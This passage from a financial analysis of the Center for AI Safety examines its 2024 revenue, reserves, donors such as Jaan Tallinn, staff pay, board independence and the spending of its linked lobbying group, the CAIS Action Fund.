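Any of these explanations would mean that the reported revenue overstates what CAIS had available. CAIS reported $22.7 million in revenue over its first two years, but its expenses and remaining net assets add up to only $17.5 million. If CAIS had recorded all four Open Philanthropy grants by the end of 2023, they equaled 71% of the $17.5 million.

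## The 2024 return: new funders, staff pay and reserves

CAIS's revenue fell 36% in 2024, the first full year after Open Philanthropy's exit grant. CAIS still took in $3.1 million more than it spent and ended the year with net assets of $11,609,718, enough to cover about 19 months of spending at that year's rate.

### Income, spending and reserves

| | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Contributions | $9,596,669 |
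| Program income | $256,598 |
| Investment income | $384,256 |
| Other revenue | −$2,438 |
| **Total revenue** | **$10,235,085** |
| Expenses | $7,163,607 |
| Surplus | $3,071,478 |
| Net assets at the end of 2023 | $8,538,240 |
| Net assets at the end of 2024 | $11,609,718 |

The negative entry is the amount that makes the other lines add up to the total. It may be a small loss on a sale of equipment.

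Spending fell 12% from 2023 to 2024. The smaller compute cluster may explain some of the drop, if CAIS had made that cut by then. Investment income was only $47 in 2022 but came to about 3.8% of average net assets in 2024, so CAIS had evidently moved much of its money into accounts or investments that paid a return.

Unlike in 2023, the surplus accounts for the whole change in net assets. Lucido puts CAIS's total assets at $12.6 million, which implies liabilities of about $1 million. If CAIS set money aside in 2023 to repay FTX, it had probably paid most of it by the end of 2024, because those liabilities are too small to include a $5.26 million reserve and there is no obvious gain in the revenue lines from cancelling one.

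The public databases give only total net assets, so the donor-restricted share is unclear without Part X of the return. That share could be almost 100%, because CAIS classed nearly all its net assets as restricted in 2022. But the largest gifts traceable to 2024 were for general support, which suggests a smaller share.

Whether 19 months is a large reserve depends on how steadily gifts arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Form 990* (2025) shows how far they can fall. The institute, an older AI safety nonprofit that spends about $6.9 million a year, received only $595,907 in contributions in 2024, less than the $894,015 it earned on investments. A charity of that size needs savings to get through such a year.

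CAIS has also taken on new costs since 2024. In June 2026 it created the post of president for Devin Kim, an engineer from Elon Musk's company xAI, and set up the Frontier Security Institute, a Washington group that works with defense and intelligence agencies. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) lists four senior staff at the institute. These costs are not in the 2024 accounts, so the 19-month figure doesn't measure how long CAIS's money would last today.

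### The funders after Open Philanthropy

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has funded many AI safety groups, is the largest donor clearly linked to 2024 in public records. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to Tallinn and a few other donors, lists three awards from him to CAIS that year, totaling $2,446,000. The other entries below come mostly from funders' tax returns compiled by Grantable.

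| Funder | 2024 amount | Recorded purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,446,000 | $2,146,000 for general support; $300,000 for policy research |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $1,050,540 | "Sciences" |
| Georgetown University | $360,869 | Subaward |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | $333,333 | AI safety research |
| Vanguard Charitable | $216,000 | CAIS's exempt purpose |
| Manifold for Charity | $190,000 | Removing hazardous knowledge from AI models |
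| Vivian & Paul Olum Charitable Foundation | $100,000 | General |
| Daffy Charitable Fund | $50,000 | General support |
| Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson | $22,000 | General support |
| Good Forever Foundation | $1,000 | General program support |
| **Total** | **$4,769,742** | |

Tallinn's $300,000 grant was for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls, including those on AI chips. Manifold for Charity runs Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects.

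A subaward is part of a larger grant that the main recipient passes on to a partner, so the money from Georgetown probably came from another funder, which the entry does not name. CAIS may have recorded some of it as program income instead of a contribution. It can't have recorded all of it that way in 2024, because the subaward was $104,271 larger than its total program income that year.

OpenAI's payment was about 3.5% of CAIS's contributions. The amount, a third of a million dollars, could be one of three equal installments totaling $1 million, but Grantable lists no others.

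Some databases also list large gifts to CAIS in 2024 from Good Ventures and Founders Pledge. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* (2026) lists about $1.9 million from Good Ventures that year. This is probably the exit grant of October 2023, since a payment made that autumn would fall in Good Ventures' financial year ending in June 2024.

The Founders Pledge gift is about 90% likely to be Tallinn's money. Cause IQ lists it as $909,000, exactly the amount that Tallinn awarded CAIS in the fund's second round of 2023, and Longterm Wiki dates a Founders Pledge gift of about that size to 2024. Tallinn seems to have paid the award through Founders Pledge, so adding the award and the gift together would count the same $909,000 twice. The match also makes it unlikely that the gift was part of CAIS's 2022 revenue, which removes one reason to doubt that FTX supplied nearly all of that year's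 money.

### How much money has no public donor

The identified gifts make up 50% of CAIS's 2024 contributions, leaving about $4.8 million with no publicly identified donor. The true share could be much higher or lower, depending on what CAIS counted in 2024 and how far a reader traces the money.

| Assumption | Share with no public donor |
|---|---|
| The funders in the table above, each counted once | 50% |
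| The same, plus Tallinn's $909,000 award | 41% |
| The same, plus the $909,000 and the exit grant | 21% |
| The funders in the table, without the three sponsors of donor-advised funds | 64% |

The highest figure leaves out the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Vanguard Charitable and Daffy, because the original donors are unknown. Some of that money could be Tallinn's, in which case it appears twice in the table of funders. The lower figures can be right only if CAIS recorded 2023 awards a year late, which accrual accounting would not normally allow for unconditional grants.

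The best single estimate is about half. Some of the rest probably came through other donor-advised funds. Impala lists the National Philanthropic Trust, which sponsors such funds, among CAIS's major supporters but gives no amount. Individuals may also have given directly.

Tallinn has since given CAIS much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $289,000 for 2025, an 88% drop, and $135,000 plus up to $357,000 in matching funds for 2026. These are recommended amounts, and the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* warns that Tallinn might not complete every grant.

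Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Good Ventures' grants, joined Tallinn as a funder in the 2026 round, but Tallinn alone funded CAIS's award. Tallinn was also the only funder of the award to METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, so the absence of Moskovitz's money is weak evidence of his view of CAIS.

CAIS's 2025 return, once public, will show whether other donors made up the difference.

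### What Hendrycks and other staff earned

Hendrycks's pay has roughly doubled since CAIS's first year, after adjusting for the short year. Cause IQ lists his 2022 pay as $119,465, equivalent to about $159,000 a year if it covered all nine months. Lucido lists the highest pay at CAIS in 2023, presumably Hendrycks's, as about $221,000 and the executive director's pay in 2024 as about $321,000. That was a 45% increase in a year when CAIS's total spending fell.

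The 2024 amounts include benefits:

| Role | Pay and benefits, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Executive director (Hendrycks) | $321,000 |
| Policy lead | $213,000 |
| Research engineer | $192,000 |
| Director | $168,000 |
| Project manager | $164,000 |
| Research engineer | $153,000 |
| Research engineer | $144,000 |

Taxable pay was probably most of each total. At the CAIS Action Fund, the linked lobbying organization, executive director Varun Krovi received $274,168 in reportable compensation and $19,807 in retirement contributions and other benefits. If benefits were the same proportion of Hendrycks's pay, his reportable compensation was about $300,000. Schedule J of CAIS's return gives the exact split and would show whether a bonus explains part of the 2024 increase.

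Six people appear on the list besides Hendrycks. The form limits ordinary employees to five, so at least one of the six must be a board member, officer or key employee. This is most likely the "director", who may be a paid board member, although Lucido classes the job as operational. Any employee missing from the list therefore probably earned no more than about $144,000.

The seven people listed received about $1.36 million between them, or 19% of CAIS's expenses.

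According to *Dan HENDRYCKS* (2025), a profile published by the Singapore Conference on AI, Hendrycks receives a symbolic $1 salary for advising xAI on safety and holds no equity in the company. That salary is sometimes mistakenly attributed to CAIS.

In the same year and city, Krovi earned a total of $293,975, 8% less than Hendrycks, for running an organization with four employees and a third of CAIS's spending. Their jobs differ, since Krovi runs a lobbying group while Hendrycks manages a charity and leads technical research. Hendrycks's pay was high compared with that of CAIS's own engineers, but comparable to what the Action Fund paid for a smaller job.

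CAIS must state in Part VI of its return whether independent people approved its director's pay using data on comparable jobs, and describe the process on Schedule O. The databases omit CAIS's answer but include the Action Fund's. According to Siviq, the Action Fund's policy is to gather market data and then get written approval from "a disinterested board". CAIS may or may not follow the same policy.

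The Action Fund set Krovi's own pay somewhat differently. According to its return, management reviewed comparable salaries before the fund hired him in September 2023. The fund also relies on a tax rule that exempts fixed pay in a newcomer's first contract from penalties for overpaying insiders. That exemption would not normally cover a later raise for a founder like Hendrycks, so CAIS has more reason to document an independent decision.

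### A major donor on the board

Tallinn sits on CAIS's board, according to SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN*, another profile from the Singapore conference. His 2024 awards equaled about a quarter of CAIS's contributions that year.

On Form 990, a charity reports how many of its voting board members are independent, but not which ones. The IRS definition of independence mainly excludes people paid by the charity or a related organization, and people with certain business or family dealings with the charity. Donations of any size do not disqualify a member, so CAIS could count Tallinn as independent even though it relies heavily on his gifts.

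The definition makes sense for identifying directors who might profit from the charity. A donor who gives millions has good reason to watch how the charity spends the money. But the definition doesn't measure influence, and other directors may hesitate to overrule someone who could withdraw a quarter of the budget. This matters especially for pay. Lucido mentions two unpaid people on CAIS's 2024 list. If they are the outside directors and Tallinn is one of them, he probably had a lot of influence over Hendrycks's pay.

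### The CAIS Action Fund

CAIS's own return leaves out most of the group's lobbying, which the Action Fund carries out and reports separately. The Action Fund was tiny in 2023 and grew quickly the next year:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Action Fund revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 |
| Action Fund expenses | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |
| Action Fund net assets at year end | $579,731 | $1,762,122 |
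| CAIS expenses | $8,134,449 | $7,163,607 |
| Expenses of both organizations | $8,273,588 | $9,558,369 |

CAIS spent 12% less in 2024, but CAIS and the Action Fund together spent 16% more. The combined figures would be slightly too high if CAIS gave money to the Action Fund, since the same dollars would appear as expenses in both returns.

The Action Fund spent 73% of its 2024 total on outside services: $501,237 for lobbying, $476,914 for legal services and $765,098 for other services, compared with $570,202 for its own staff. It co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The Center for AI Safety says the Action Fund also helped secure money from Congress for AI safety.

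The Action Fund reported that no contractor received more than $100,000. For that to be true, it would have had to divide its lobbying fees among at least six firms or individuals, and its fees for all three kinds of service among at least 18. It's more likely that whoever prepared the return entered zero by mistake, in which case the names of its main lobbyists are missing.

Tallinn is also the Action Fund's main known funder. His two 2024 awards to it totaled $2,621,000, or 74% of its contributions if it received and recorded both that year. He awarded the Action Fund and CAIS about $5.1 million combined in 2024. His support for the Action Fund fell to $772,000 in 2025, and the 2026 award list includes no award to it.

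Hendrycks is the Action Fund's president, an unpaid role listed on the return at five hours a week. The two organizations share a website, and CAIS says it launched the Action Fund. The Action Fund also reported that it was part of a consolidated audit, which combined its finances with those of at least one other organization, almost certainly CAIS.

Yet the Action Fund answered "no" to the form's question about whether it was related to any other organization. This may be technically correct, because the IRS test for nonprofits depends largely on who controls the board. The Action Fund has two voting members, probably Krovi and Hendrycks, so CAIS's director would hold only half the seats. But accountants normally consolidate nonprofits only when one controls another or the same people control both, so the two answers are hard to reconcile.

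If the Action Fund had answered "yes", it would have had to name CAIS on Schedule R, report certain transactions between them and list Hendrycks's CAIS salary beside his unpaid role. The fund reported one independent board member, presumably Hendrycks, since it pays Krovi. A salary from a related organization would have disqualified him, leaving the board with no independent members.

Some of the group's policy work remains in CAIS's accounts. A charity can advise agencies and publish policy research without treating it as lobbying, as long as it does not urge support for particular legislation. CAIS's policy lead was its second-highest-paid employee in 2024, and Tallinn's grant for export-control research went to CAIS, not the Action Fund. Neither return gives a total for the group's advocacy. The Action Fund's $2.4 million is a reasonable minimum, because nearly all its spending went to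 advocacy, but the full cost also includes an unknown part of CAIS's $7.2 million.
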